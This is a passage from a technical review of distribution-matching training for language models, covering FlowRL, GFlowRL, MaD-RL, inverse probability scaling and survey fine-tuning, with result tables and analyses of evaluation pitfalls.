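| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

Raising DPO's temperature didn't make its text as varied as GDPO's, and at a temperature of 1.5 the quality collapsed. But GDPO's win rate is so uncertain that the model could be as good as DPO or much worse. On summarization, GDPO did worse than several other methods, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the task rewarding consistency.

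The diversity score is also hard to interpret without a target. A model trained to imitate the preferred responses scored 54.6, so GDPO's outputs were more varied. That might mean that GDPO recovered neglected answers, or that it added unwanted randomness. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, the two models' scores were close, at 42.4 and 40.4. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare the model's probabilities with the preferences in the data, which is a pity because GDPO is the only one of these text methods that learned from human preferences.

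### FlowRL and long chains of reasoning

Zhu and colleagues applied trajectory balance to math and programming problems, where the reward comes from checking the final answer or the code. The policy samples eight responses to each prompt. As in GRPO, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A small three-layer network predicts ln Z from the prompt.

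Long responses caused trouble. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, up to 8,192 of them here, and the gradients grew with it until training became unstable. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log probabilities by the response's length, L. In this report's notation, the loss is

[ln Z + (1/L) ln (policy(y) / reference(y)) − normalized reward(y)/β]²

They multiply it by a clipped importance weight because they reuse each batch of responses for several updates, and the policy has changed by the later ones.

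Without the division by length, and with fixed rewards, FlowRL would be a different way of training toward the standard RLHF target, in which correct answers keep the relative probabilities they have under the reference model. Normalizing the rewards within each group also makes the target change with the share of correct answers. When half of a group is correct, correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get −1, but when seven of eight are correct, correct answers get 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

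Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, work out what the division by length does to the optimum:

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(L × [normalized reward(y)/β − ln Z])

Z no longer cancels when comparing responses of different lengths. Suppose the reference model gives a correct 500-token answer and a correct 1,000-token answer 25% of the time each, and is otherwise wrong. The optimum removes the wrong answers, but it gives the shorter correct answer 39% of the time and the longer one 61%. If the reference model gives each correct answer only 0.5% of the time, the split becomes 7% and 93%. Liu, Xu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because responses to the same reasoning problem tend to have similar lengths. That seems reasonable for easy problems, but the distortion grows as correct answers become rarer under the reference model.

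The headline results are gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on math. These are percentage points, and they come from the larger of two models, Qwen2.5-32B. Each score is the average accuracy over 16 tries per problem:

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
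| MATH-500 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Minerva | 27.0 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 38.2 |
| Olympiad | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 51.8 |
| Average | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6, GRPO 32.5 and PPO 32.0, a gain of only 3 to 4 points for FlowRL. FlowRL was also ahead on three programming tests. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,549 with FlowRL, 1,403 with PPO and 1,314 with GRPO.

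FlowRL's higher average accuracy is surprising at first, because the method is meant to preserve variety and, by definition, no policy has a higher average reward than the optimum of reward maximization. If FlowRL is more accurate, it must have learned faster, explored better or generalized better to new problems, or else the baselines trained badly. GRPO's fall on Minerva from 27.0 to 19.0, below the untrained model, is some reason to suspect the baselines. Engineering details also had large effects. Removing the importance weight lowered the 7B model's average from 35.6 to 26.7, a drop nearly three times FlowRL's lead over GRPO.

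To measure variety, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate the range of approaches in each model's solutions to AIME problems. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next-best method. They didn't measure how closely any trained model matched its target distribution, so although FlowRL's solutions were more accurate and more varied, the experiments don't show that it samples them in the proportions its objective specifies.

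### Replacing the learned Z

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that FlowRL's network for Z is useless at best. The policy starts as a capable language model and needs only small changes, while the network starts from random values and has a few hundred updates to learn a difficult function of the prompt. They tested this by replacing the network's output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average math scores were:

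| Source of ln Z | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network (FlowRL) | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Random numbers | 36.2 | 44.7 |
| Estimate from the group (GFlowRL) | 40.9 | 50.4 |

For the 7B model, noise worked as well as the learned network. The link with reverse KL explains how this is possible, since errors in ln Z cancel on average when the samples come from the current policy. Dividing by length makes the cancellation slightly inexact, because an overestimate of ln Z then pushes the policy toward longer responses. For the 32B model, noise lowered the score by nearly 4 points, so the claim that the network contributes almost nothing holds only for the 7B model.

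There is better evidence that the network makes training unstable. In the public log of a FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while it never exceeded 6.2 for GRPO or GFlowRL. FlowRL also failed to train two *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

GFlowRL estimates ln Z from the responses the policy has already written for the prompt. If the policy matched the target, r(y)/β + ln reference(y) − ln policy(y) would equal ln Z for every response, so GFlowRL averages this quantity over those responses. Until the policy matches the target, the average is too low by the reverse KL divergence. For the 95.5/4.5 drinks policy with a 70/30 target, the estimate is −0.21 instead of 0. This changes the residuals to 0.10 for coffee and −2.10 for tea, which average to zero over the policy's samples. The estimate therefore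 works like the baseline in f-DPG. Without length normalization and the method's other safeguards, GFlowRL's update is the reverse KL update with a baseline. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that a policy with zero loss matches the target under the same simplification, but they note that this doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a policy.

One safeguard limits how far a single response can move the policy. Removing it lowered the 7B model's average from 40.9 to 37.0. Liu, Xu and colleagues set a looser limit on one side so that rare correct answers could gain probability quickly. But with the signs in their published formula, the tighter limit applies to negative residuals, which occur when the policy gives a response too rarely. In the drinks example, tea would regain probability more slowly.

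GFlowRL trained both mixture-of-experts models successfully. The larger one, with 235 billion parameters, averaged 81.3 on the math tests before training, 82.4 after 100 steps of GRPO and 83.4 after 30 steps of GFlowRL. For the smaller models, the scores for FlowRL, GRPO and PPO are identical to those that Zhu and colleagues published, but GFlowRL used 16 responses per prompt, where FlowRL used 8, and was tested with different sampling settings. Some of its 5-point gain over FlowRL at 7B may come from these differences.

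The most relevant result for coverage comes from programming. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared their 14-billion-parameter GFlowRL model with DeepCoder, which started from the same model but was trained with a version of GRPO. With 16 tries at each of 408 Codeforces problems, GFlowRL solved 257 and DeepCoder solved 151. GFlowRL solved 108 problems that DeepCoder did not, while DeepCoder solved only two that GFlowRL did not. In at least one of its failures, DeepCoder never produced a program, so part of the gap may be due to unfinished responses rather than missing ideas.

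An AI judge rated the diversity of solutions on a five-point scale, giving GFlowRL 3.93, FlowRL 2.64, GRPO 1.21 and PPO 1.15. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how closely samples matched a target distribution only on an artificial problem, a mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO's samples had concentrated on one peak, while FlowRL's were still nearly uniform, with or without a learned Z. GFlowRL spread its samples over the peaks more successfully. These results are shown only in plots, without a measured divergence, and are weak evidence about whether a language model would match its target.

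Accuracy can't show whether a model samples in proportion to its target distribution. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the target's temperature fifteenfold, from the equivalent of β = 1 to β = 1/15, and average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%. This makes sense when the reward is a correctness check, because sharpening the target changes little once wrong answers have almost no probability. With human preferences, the same sharpening would nearly eliminate the minority's answer.

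### Image models

Researchers have also tested these objectives against reward maximization on image models, with rewards learned from human ratings. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a loss that balances the flow at each step of image generation and also uses the gradient of the reward. Their model's reward for aesthetic quality rose from 5.83 to 7.90, and its diversity fell from 35.9 to 29.7. Maximizing the reward directly raised it to 10.21 but cut diversity to 6.4. With the GFlowNet loss, a sharper target sped up training but reduced diversity further. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, found almost no such trade-off on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model. Their method generates 27 images per prompt and compares each image's share of the group's total probability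 with its share of the total exponentiated reward, so Z cancels. Trained on PickScore, a model of human preference, it scored 24.28 for reward and 0.252 for diversity, while Flow-GRPO, a reward-maximizing method with a KL penalty, scored 24.21 and 0.209. Li and colleagues credit forward KL for the diversity, but they weight the policy's own samples by a log ratio, which is how reverse KL is computed. Neither paper measures how closely the image models match their targets. In a toy problem in *TMPO*, the new method covered every rewarded cluster, while GRPO collapsed onto one.

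## Matching proportions of outcomes instead of whole texts

An objective can also fix how often each outcome occurs without constraining the wording. If all the texts that suggest tea count as one outcome, having more paraphrases than coffee does not make tea more likely. The feature constraints that Khalifa and colleagues used for gender balance work this way, but they require fitting coefficients before training. Newer methods skip that step by counting outcomes during training.

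### Turning counts into rewards

Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta built MaD-RL to run inside GRPO. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of 16 or 32 responses, and a program sorts them into categories and compares each category's share of the group with its target share. Each response gets a reward based on the gap in its own category. Giving every response the same reward, based on how well the whole group matches the target, wouldn't work. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so identical rewards all become zero and give the policy nothing to learn from, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav prove in *Sample What You Say* (2026).

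Kulkarni and colleagues derive the reward from a divergence, as f-DPG does, but their divergence compares shares of outcomes instead of probabilities of texts. In the table, t is the target share and p is the policy's share. The numbers are for a step size of 1, a 70/30 target and a policy that suggests coffee 90% of the time.

| Version | Reward | Coffee | Tea | Change in coffee's log odds | Where the reward becomes infinite |
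|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (squared error) | t − p | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.036 | Nowhere |
| Forward KL | t/p − 1 | −0.222 | 2 | −0.200 | A wanted outcome's share falls to zero |
| Reverse KL | ln(t/p) | −0.251 | 1.099 | −0.121 | As for forward KL, and also when an outcome with a target of zero occurs |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln[(t + p)/2p] | −0.059 | 0.347 | −0.036 | A wanted outcome's share falls to zero |

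The forward KL update takes the split from 90/10 to 88/12, the same step that DPG takes in this example.

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the differences between the versions when there are only two outcomes. In a group of nine coffees and one tea, all four versions give −1/3 to each coffee and 3 to the tea. The choice of divergence therefore matters only if there are more than two outcomes or the developer adds another reward, such as one for correct answers.

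In a group of 16, the share of any outcome that appears is at least 1/16, so the forward KL reward for tea can't exceed 0.3 × 16 − 1 = 3.8. However, an outcome that is missing from the group gets no reward, and an outcome the model produces 10% of the time is missing from 19% of such groups. With reverse KL, a response in a category with a target of zero would get a reward of minus infinity, so Kulkarni and colleagues give excluded categories a small positive target.

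### Inverse probability scaling

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* arrives at the forward KL reward from a different direction. It starts with a policy that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the gradient of the average reward. The log odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is outcome i's reward minus the average. Each term contains the outcome's own probability because the policy samples common outcomes more often. Suppose coffee and tea both earn a reward of 1 and make up 60% and 30% of responses, while the other 10% name no drink and earn 0. Both drinks are 0.1 above average, but the log odds of coffee against tea rise at a rate of 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.03. The more common of two equally good answers pulls ahead.

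The paper overstates its argument in two places. It describes collapse as inevitable even with equal rewards, but equal rewards make every aᵢ zero, so the equation gives no drift. It also treats entropy bonuses as only delaying collapse, but an entropy bonus changes the optimum. With a weight of 1 and Bradley–Terry rewards, the optimum for the drinks is exactly 70/30.

The proposed remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. Taken literally, this gives an objective that no policy can improve:

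Σ p(o) × r(o)/p(o) = Σ r(o)

The right side is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero. The method works only because it holds the probability in the denominator fixed when it takes the gradient, which the paper states. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate

r(i) − p(i) × Σ r(o)

This is zero when each outcome's probability is its share of the total reward. The derivation is correct, but the update follows the gradient of forward KL from the reward-proportional target, multiplied by the total reward, rather than maximizing the stated objective. The convergence proof relies on a quantity that always falls during training, which is this forward KL plus a constant.

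In the drinks example, let the rewards be the vote shares, 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. When the policy's split is 90/10, the scaled rewards are 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 for coffee and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for tea. Their average under the policy is 1, and subtracting it gives −0.222 and 2, the same as MaD-RL's forward KL rewards, so the split again moves to 88/12. Ordinary reward maximization would have raised coffee's log odds by 0.036.

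GRPO never differentiates rewards, so the denominator is treated as a constant. The program estimates each outcome's probability from the group and sets a floor under the estimate to prevent extreme rewards. A high floor can eliminate rare outcomes. With a floor of 0.2, an outcome whose target and current share are both 10% gets a reward of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while the 90% outcome gets 1, so training eliminates the rarer outcome.

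Most of the paper's experiments measure coverage, the proportion of valid answers that a model finds. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with many valid answers, each earning the same reward. Coverage was 16% with GRPO and 44% with inverse scaling for causal graphs, 32% and 90% for 3D structures, and 10% and 61% for logical expressions. The results were erratic, though. For causal graphs with a floor of 0.2, coverage was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

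A grid game with a known target and unequal rewards tested proportions directly. Inverse scaling cut the error from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions and from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four. GRPO, which had an entropy bonus in this test, still concentrated on one peak in two dimensions.

### How the rest of the group shifts the target

Subtracting the group's average reward is normally harmless because one response doesn't affect the others' rewards. But here, each extra coffee response lowers the reward of every other coffee response in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the average then gives a response credit for lowering the others' rewards. For share-matching rewards, this favors the majority answer.

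If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, their formula predicts that training with MaD-RL's L2 reward and a 70/30 target settles at about 73/27 with groups of 16. With groups of four, it settles at 90/10, so a policy that starts at 90/10 gets no push toward the target on average. With groups of two, it goes to 100/0. The error is much smaller with the forward KL reward, where training settles at 70.1/29.9 with groups of 16.

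Arabi and colleagues use a version of the L2 reward that excludes each response when calculating its outcome's share. With their groups of 64, the split should settle at 70.3/29.7. Gao and colleagues remove the bias completely with Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. The optimum is then the target at any group size, including two.

### How closely MaD-RL matches its targets

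Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve math problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target gave each language a 20% share. The other excluded two languages and gave the remaining three a third each. The original model wrote nearly everything in English or Python, so they first fine-tuned it on solutions in all five languages for each task. They then combined the reward for matching the target shares with a reward for correct answers.

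| Problems | Accuracy, GRPO for correctness only (%) | Accuracy, MaD-RL (%) | Jensen–Shannon from the three-language target, reverse KL reward | Same, L2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7 | 80.2–84.0 | 0.0064 | 0.0218 |
| MATH | 46.7 | 38.1–45.4 | 0.0065 | 0.0291 |
| CodeContests | 37.9 | 31.7–35.2 | 0.0059 | 0.0949 |

A model that wrote a quarter of its programs in the excluded languages and split the rest evenly would have a divergence of about 0.095. A divergence of 0.0059 would put that share below 2%. With the five-language target, the median divergence was below 0.008 on both math datasets for every version of the reward, an error of at most about five percentage points per language. Models trained with GRPO for correctness alone drifted toward Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests.

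Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Some of this drop comes from the targets, since the three-language programming target excludes Python and C++, the model's strongest languages.

These targets are easier than a 70/30 split in one respect, because every wanted language has the same share and the bias from subtracting the group average disappears when shares are equal. The scores also pool 800 responses to 200 problems, so a model could score well by always answering some problems in French and others in Hindi. Another task, in which the model picked one of five listed options, is simpler but provides a stricter test, because the responses to each prompt have to match the target proportions. On new topics with an equal-share target, the divergence was 0.047 for the forward KL reward and 0.090 for L2, compared with about 0.017 for a perfect sampler. For forward KL, this means a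 typical error of roughly ten percentage points per option.

MaD-RL can also lose a wanted category, which fell below 2% of responses in some runs. When all the responses in a group belong to the same category, they get the same reward for matching shares, so subtracting the group's average cancels that reward.

Kulkarni and colleagues don't compare MaD-RL with entropy bonuses or higher temperatures. Arabi and colleagues tested temperature on prompts that tell the model which distribution to sample from. When asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose heads with probability 68%. Changing the temperature can't bring this below 50%, because it doesn't change which answer is most likely. Training with Arabi and colleagues' outcome reward lowered the probability of heads to 4%.

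The test measured total variation beyond what sampling noise would produce, on 100 targets from unfamiliar families of distributions. The untrained model scored 0.589. Choosing the best temperature separately for each target, with the answer known, lowered this only to 0.478. Training with the outcome reward lowered it to 0.376, with almost no change in general knowledge or instruction following. Supervised training on the stated probabilities lowered it to 0.406, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.4% to 48.2%.

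### Training on survey results

A survey provides the target shares directly. If the answer is a single option letter, training requires no sampling, because a program can read the model's probabilities for the letters and minimize the forward KL from the survey percentages to them. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, using 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. Each prompt named one group, such as people living in the South.

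The error measure was Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn one distribution into the other. For testing, OpinionQA supplied new topics from Pew, and the General Social Survey supplied questions from another institution.

| Source of the predicted shares | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
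| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between the best prompt's error and human sampling error on OpinionQA, and half of it on the General Social Survey. It also helped with groups that weren't in the training data. For people aged 18 to 29, the error of a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Suh and colleagues estimate that another 7-billion-parameter model would need 25 times as many examples to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

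Jo got a similar result with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning lowered the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on held-out questions. The best single temperature for all questions gave 0.17. Choosing a temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey result in advance.

Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, asking a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a random adult from a given country. On 510 new questions, Team-GRPO with two samples per question lowered the squared error from 0.20 to 0.08, while GRPO raised it to 0.49 because the model nearly always chose the same answer. A model that answered 90/10 or 50/50 when the survey result was 70/30 would have an error of 0.08, so even Team-GRPO did not closely match the survey proportions. With eight samples per question, the reward from Arabi and colleagues did as well as Team-GRPO.

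A model can match a population's overall shares and still miss the differences between groups. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model the profile of a survey respondent and asked for that person's answer. Their reward combines accuracy with the gap between human and model shares in one of the respondent's demographic groups. Because the same question rarely comes up twice in a batch, they keep a running average of the model's shares. On held-out questions, they measured the divergence from human shares and the correlation between the model's group differences and the real ones:

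| Method | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|
| True overall shares for everyone | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Untrained model | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Supervised training with forward KL | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy only | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy plus group shares | 0.088 | 0.33 |

Adding group shares to the reward reduced the divergence by 15% with almost no loss of accuracy. Supervised training came much closer to the human shares but lost most of the differences between groups.

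But that comparison is unfair to supervised survey training. In this version, the prompt describes a whole person, but the target is the answer shares of one randomly chosen group the person belongs to. A 70-year-old Republican woman from Texas might be paired with the shares for women once and for Southerners the next time. The best prediction is then an average over all her groups, which is close to the overall result. Suh and colleagues instead name only the group whose shares they use in the prompt, and their fine-tuned model reproduced much of the pattern of disagreement between education levels.

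### Classifiers and lists of outcomes

Counting outcomes requires a program that identifies the outcome each text expresses. This is easy for option letters and programming languages but harder for opinions in free text. Suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of coffees for teas and 10% of teas for coffees. If it labels 70% of a policy's outputs as coffee and 30% as tea, the true split is 75/25, and nothing in training would reveal the error.

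The list of outcomes also has to be complete and available to the model. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the five options from the prompt, the divergence under the forward KL reward rose from 0.047 to 0.141, and the share of answers outside the list rose from 2% to 18%.

Jo tried open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, to which 100 people had given short answers. A program grouped the model's answers by embedding similarity, so that "umbrella" and "parasol" could count as one. Fine-tuning reduced total variation on new questions only from 0.74 to 0.67, and for a fifth of those questions the model produced no answer that matched a human one. Some of the remaining error may come from the grouping, because a stricter or looser similarity threshold changes which answers count as the same.

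### Variety within an outcome

Every wording of an outcome gets the same reward for matching shares, so the reward doesn't keep the wording varied. For example, one of the inverse-scaling experiments used a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, with 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up almost always at the destination with 35 routes. Inverse scaling visited both about equally often, but it used only a few of the routes to each.

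A KL penalty can protect the wording, because it splits into two parts:

KL(policy || reference) = KL between the outcome shares + Σ share × KL between the wordings within each outcome

The reward for matching shares depends only on the outcomes, so the second part is zero at the optimum. Within each outcome, the wordings therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference model, however small β is. But the first part pulls the shares toward the reference model. If the reference model's shares are 90/10 and β = 0.04, the value used in MaD-RL, the optimum is 72.5/27.5 for L2 and 71.1/28.9 for forward KL, ignoring GRPO's normalization. Penalizing only the second part would preserve the wording without moving the shares.

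A reward for correctness weakens this protection, because it scores some texts higher than others within the same outcome. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how often their model used each language, but not how varied its solutions were within a language.

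## Checking the match and measuring the cost in quality

An evaluator can check a trained model against its target by counting outcomes, comparing the model's odds between pairs of responses with the odds a reward model implies, or estimating the model's divergence from an explicit target. Each check misses some mismatches, and all of them depend on sampling from the model with the right settings.

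The target describes the policy at a temperature of 1, with no filter on unlikely tokens. Developers often test with other settings, which can raise accuracy but also change the proportions. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested their math models with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If a model answers "coffee" or "tea" in the correct 70/30 split, this filter removes tea. A temperature of 0.6 with no filter turns the same split into about 80/20.

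### Pairwise odds against the reward model

If the target is the softmax of the reward, the gap in log probability between two responses should equal their gap in reward. An evaluator can test this by fitting a line through many pairs:

ln [policy(A)/policy(B)] = a × [r(A) − r(B)] + b × ln [reference(A)/reference(B)]

Preference matching requires a = 1 and b = 0. Standard RLHF at β = 0.1 should give a = 10 and b = 1, and Soft Preference Learning should give a = 1/α and b = β/α. Adding the difference in length to the equation would show whether length explains part of the odds.

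Preference-matching divergence averages such comparisons, so a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Xiao and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores of individual pairs. The whole distribution lay closer to zero with their method than with KL-regularized training, so a few outliers probably don't explain the improvement.

If the policy writes both responses in each pair, many pairs only compare different wordings of the same answer. A 95.5/4.5 policy produces a coffee and a tea in only 8.7% of pairs, and the policy at the β = 0.1 optimum does so in about one pair in 21,500. A fixed set of pairs that includes minority answers avoids this problem. Pairs still don't measure the total probability of the two responses, so a model could have perfect odds between them and mostly write something else.

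The biggest gap is between the reward model and people's preferences. If people prefer coffee 70% of the time but the reward model implies 80%, a policy that suggests coffee 80% of the time gets a perfect score despite being ten percentage points off. Xiao and colleagues describe their result in the abstract as better alignment with human preferences, but their metric compares the policy only with the reward model. Checking the match with people requires new human choices that weren't used to train the reward model.

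### Divergences estimated from samples

When the target distribution is explicit, an evaluator can use importance sampling to estimate the divergence between the model and the target. Go and colleagues did this for four divergences. On one of their word tasks, their estimate of the normalizing constant Z converged to the true value.

The method can fail badly on a collapsed policy. Suppose the target weights are 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, so Z = 1, and the policy suggests tea once in 43,000 responses. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 98% chance of containing no tea. If it contains none, every weight is 0.7, so the evaluator estimates Z as 0.7 and concludes that the target is 100% coffee. The estimated forward and reverse KL are then both zero, which looks like a perfect match, but the true values are 2.59 and 0.356.

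Samples from a second source can prevent this. A hundred responses from the 90/10 reference model contain about ten teas, which is enough to show that the policy neglects them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, use a similar idea to estimate Z for math problems that their starting model rarely solves. They take eight solutions per problem from a 235-billion-parameter model and weight each one by

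[reference(y) / stronger model(y)] × exp(r(y)/β)

The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, as long as the stronger model can produce every response that the target can. Taking the logarithm of the average introduces a small error, which shrinks with more samples. Averaging the logarithms instead gives an estimate that is too low even with many samples.

The *effective sample size* is a useful warning sign. It is roughly the number of samples divided by one plus the variance of the normalized weights. For a 70/30 target, 100 samples from a 90/10 model are equivalent to about 69 samples from the target, while 100 samples from a 99.9/0.1 model are equivalent to about one. The calculation has to use the true variance or samples from a second source, because the model's own samples can be misleading. In the example with no tea, all the weights are equal, so the samples look ideal.

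Reporting more than one divergence also helps, because a policy can do well on one and badly on the others, as the policy trained with reverse KL did in Go and colleagues' sentiment task.

### Counting outcomes

For a survey answer or a drink, counting is the most direct check. If the true share is p, the standard error after n independent samples is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

With a 70% share and 100 samples, this is 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% range is about ±9 points. For a range of ±2 points, the evaluator needs

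n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² ≈ 2,017

One hundred samples are therefore enough to distinguish a 70/30 split from 95/5, but not from 75/25. If none of the samples are tea, tea's true share could still be as high as 3%.

The human figure also has sampling error. If the 70% comes from a survey of 1,000 people, the difference between the human and model shares is uncertain by about ±3.5 points, even with 2,017 model responses. Sampling noise also makes a divergence look larger than it is. With 100 samples, a perfect 70/30 sampler will be off by 3.7 points on average, so an evaluator should compare a model's score with that of a simulated perfect sampler.

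Combining responses across prompts requires fewer samples, but it can hide a collapse to one answer per prompt. If a model always answers "coffee" to 70% of prompts and "tea" to the other 30%, the combined split is still 70/30. Drawing two responses to each prompt reveals the collapse, because they should agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time and this model's agree every time. For a target of five equally common languages, the expected agreement is 20%. Kulkarni and colleagues drew four solutions per problem, so their data would allow this test.

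The total also has to include answers outside the list. If 20% of responses name no drink and the rest split 70/30 between coffee and tea, the real shares are 56% coffee, 24% tea and 20% neither. Dropping the last group would make the match to a 70/30 target look perfect. Kulkarni and colleagues keep such responses in the total during training and report how often they occur.

Finally, one successful run isn't enough. Kulkarni and colleagues' main figures are medians over twelve runs, which cover each of four weights on correctness with three random seeds. A median fairly summarizes a typical run, but it can hide the runs that lost a category.

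### Why diversity and average reward can't show a match

If people prefer a 70/30 split, a 50/50 model is more diverse but further from what they want. The same problem affects the AI judges that researchers use to rate variety. Liu, Xu and colleagues' judge gives each set of 16 solutions to a math problem a score from 1 to 5. It is supposed to give a 2 if 11 to 13 solutions use the same approach, and a 5 if there are at least four approaches and none appears more than three times. If the target were a 70/30 split between two approaches, a perfect sampler would typically use the main one 11 times and get a 2, while a model that spread its answers evenly over six approaches would get a 5.

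The scores can't be compared between papers either, because the models, training and judges differed. On competition problems from the AIME, GRPO got 1.21 from Liu, Xu and colleagues' judge, about 3.0 in Wang and colleagues' tests, and 3.93 in *PowerFlow* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

Comparing a model's outputs with a known target can reveal errors that diversity scores miss. FlowRL got more than twice GRPO's diversity score, yet it missed the three peaks of the artificial target from Liu, Xu and colleagues. It also mattered when the fit was checked, because GRPO fitted that target best after 100 steps and only later collapsed.

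*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) compares GRPO with two proportional methods, its own reward rescaling and a GFlowNet, on a target with four equally high peaks. GRPO had the highest average reward because its samples clustered tightly around one peak. Reward rescaling covered all four peaks and came closer to the target weights. It also beat the GFlowNet on most measures of the match.

### How many people get the answer they prefer

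Proportional sampling has a cost even if training works perfectly. A model that always suggests coffee gives 70% of people their preferred drink. A proportional model satisfies 70% of coffee drinkers and 30% of tea drinkers, for a total of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

The comparison reverses if people see several independent suggestions. With three suggestions, the chance that at least one is the preferred drink is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% for a coffee drinker and 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% for a tea drinker, or about 88% overall.

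| Suggestions per person | Always coffee (%) | 70/30 (%) | 50/50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 79 | 75 |
| 3 | 70 | 88 | 87.5 |

With two suggestions, 70/30 is the best split. With three, 60/40 is slightly better and satisfies 89% of people. If the goal is only to satisfy as many people as possible, a single response that offers both drinks does better than any of these. Proportional sampling makes more sense when the proportions matter, as in a simulated survey.

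This calculation also affects how an evaluator should measure lost quality. A perfect 70/30 model has a lower average reward than one that always suggests coffee, so a drop from 0.847 to 0.593 is part of the target, and only a further drop is a failure of training. With human ratings, an evaluator can compare responses within each drink, which separates badly written answers from well-written minority ones. For problems with checkable answers, evaluators should report accuracy both for one try and for many, since several methods in this field raise one and lower the other.

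### Outside tests of FlowRL

Inventors ran most of the comparisons in this field. FlowRL is an exception, because competing researchers have used it as a baseline. Wang and colleagues trained it alongside GRPO and GSPO, a version of GRPO that computes importance ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens. All the methods had the same starting models, data and training software. The scores are average accuracy on six math tests:

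| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 | 32.8 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.7 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

The FlowRL paper reported a lead of about 3 points over GRPO with the 7B model, but Wang and colleagues found a lead of only 0.4. With the 4B model, they found a lead of 15 points over GRPO, but GSPO, which also maximizes reward, made up most of that difference. On programming problems with 16 tries, FlowRL solved 30.9%, GSPO 29.9% and GRPO 27.7%. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own method and had no reason to favor FlowRL, so its small advantage over good reward maximization seems credible.

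Other GFlowNet methods did worse. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests on the 7B model, an earlier method with a single Z for all prompts averaged 29.5, compared with 32.5 for GRPO.

### Moral reasoning

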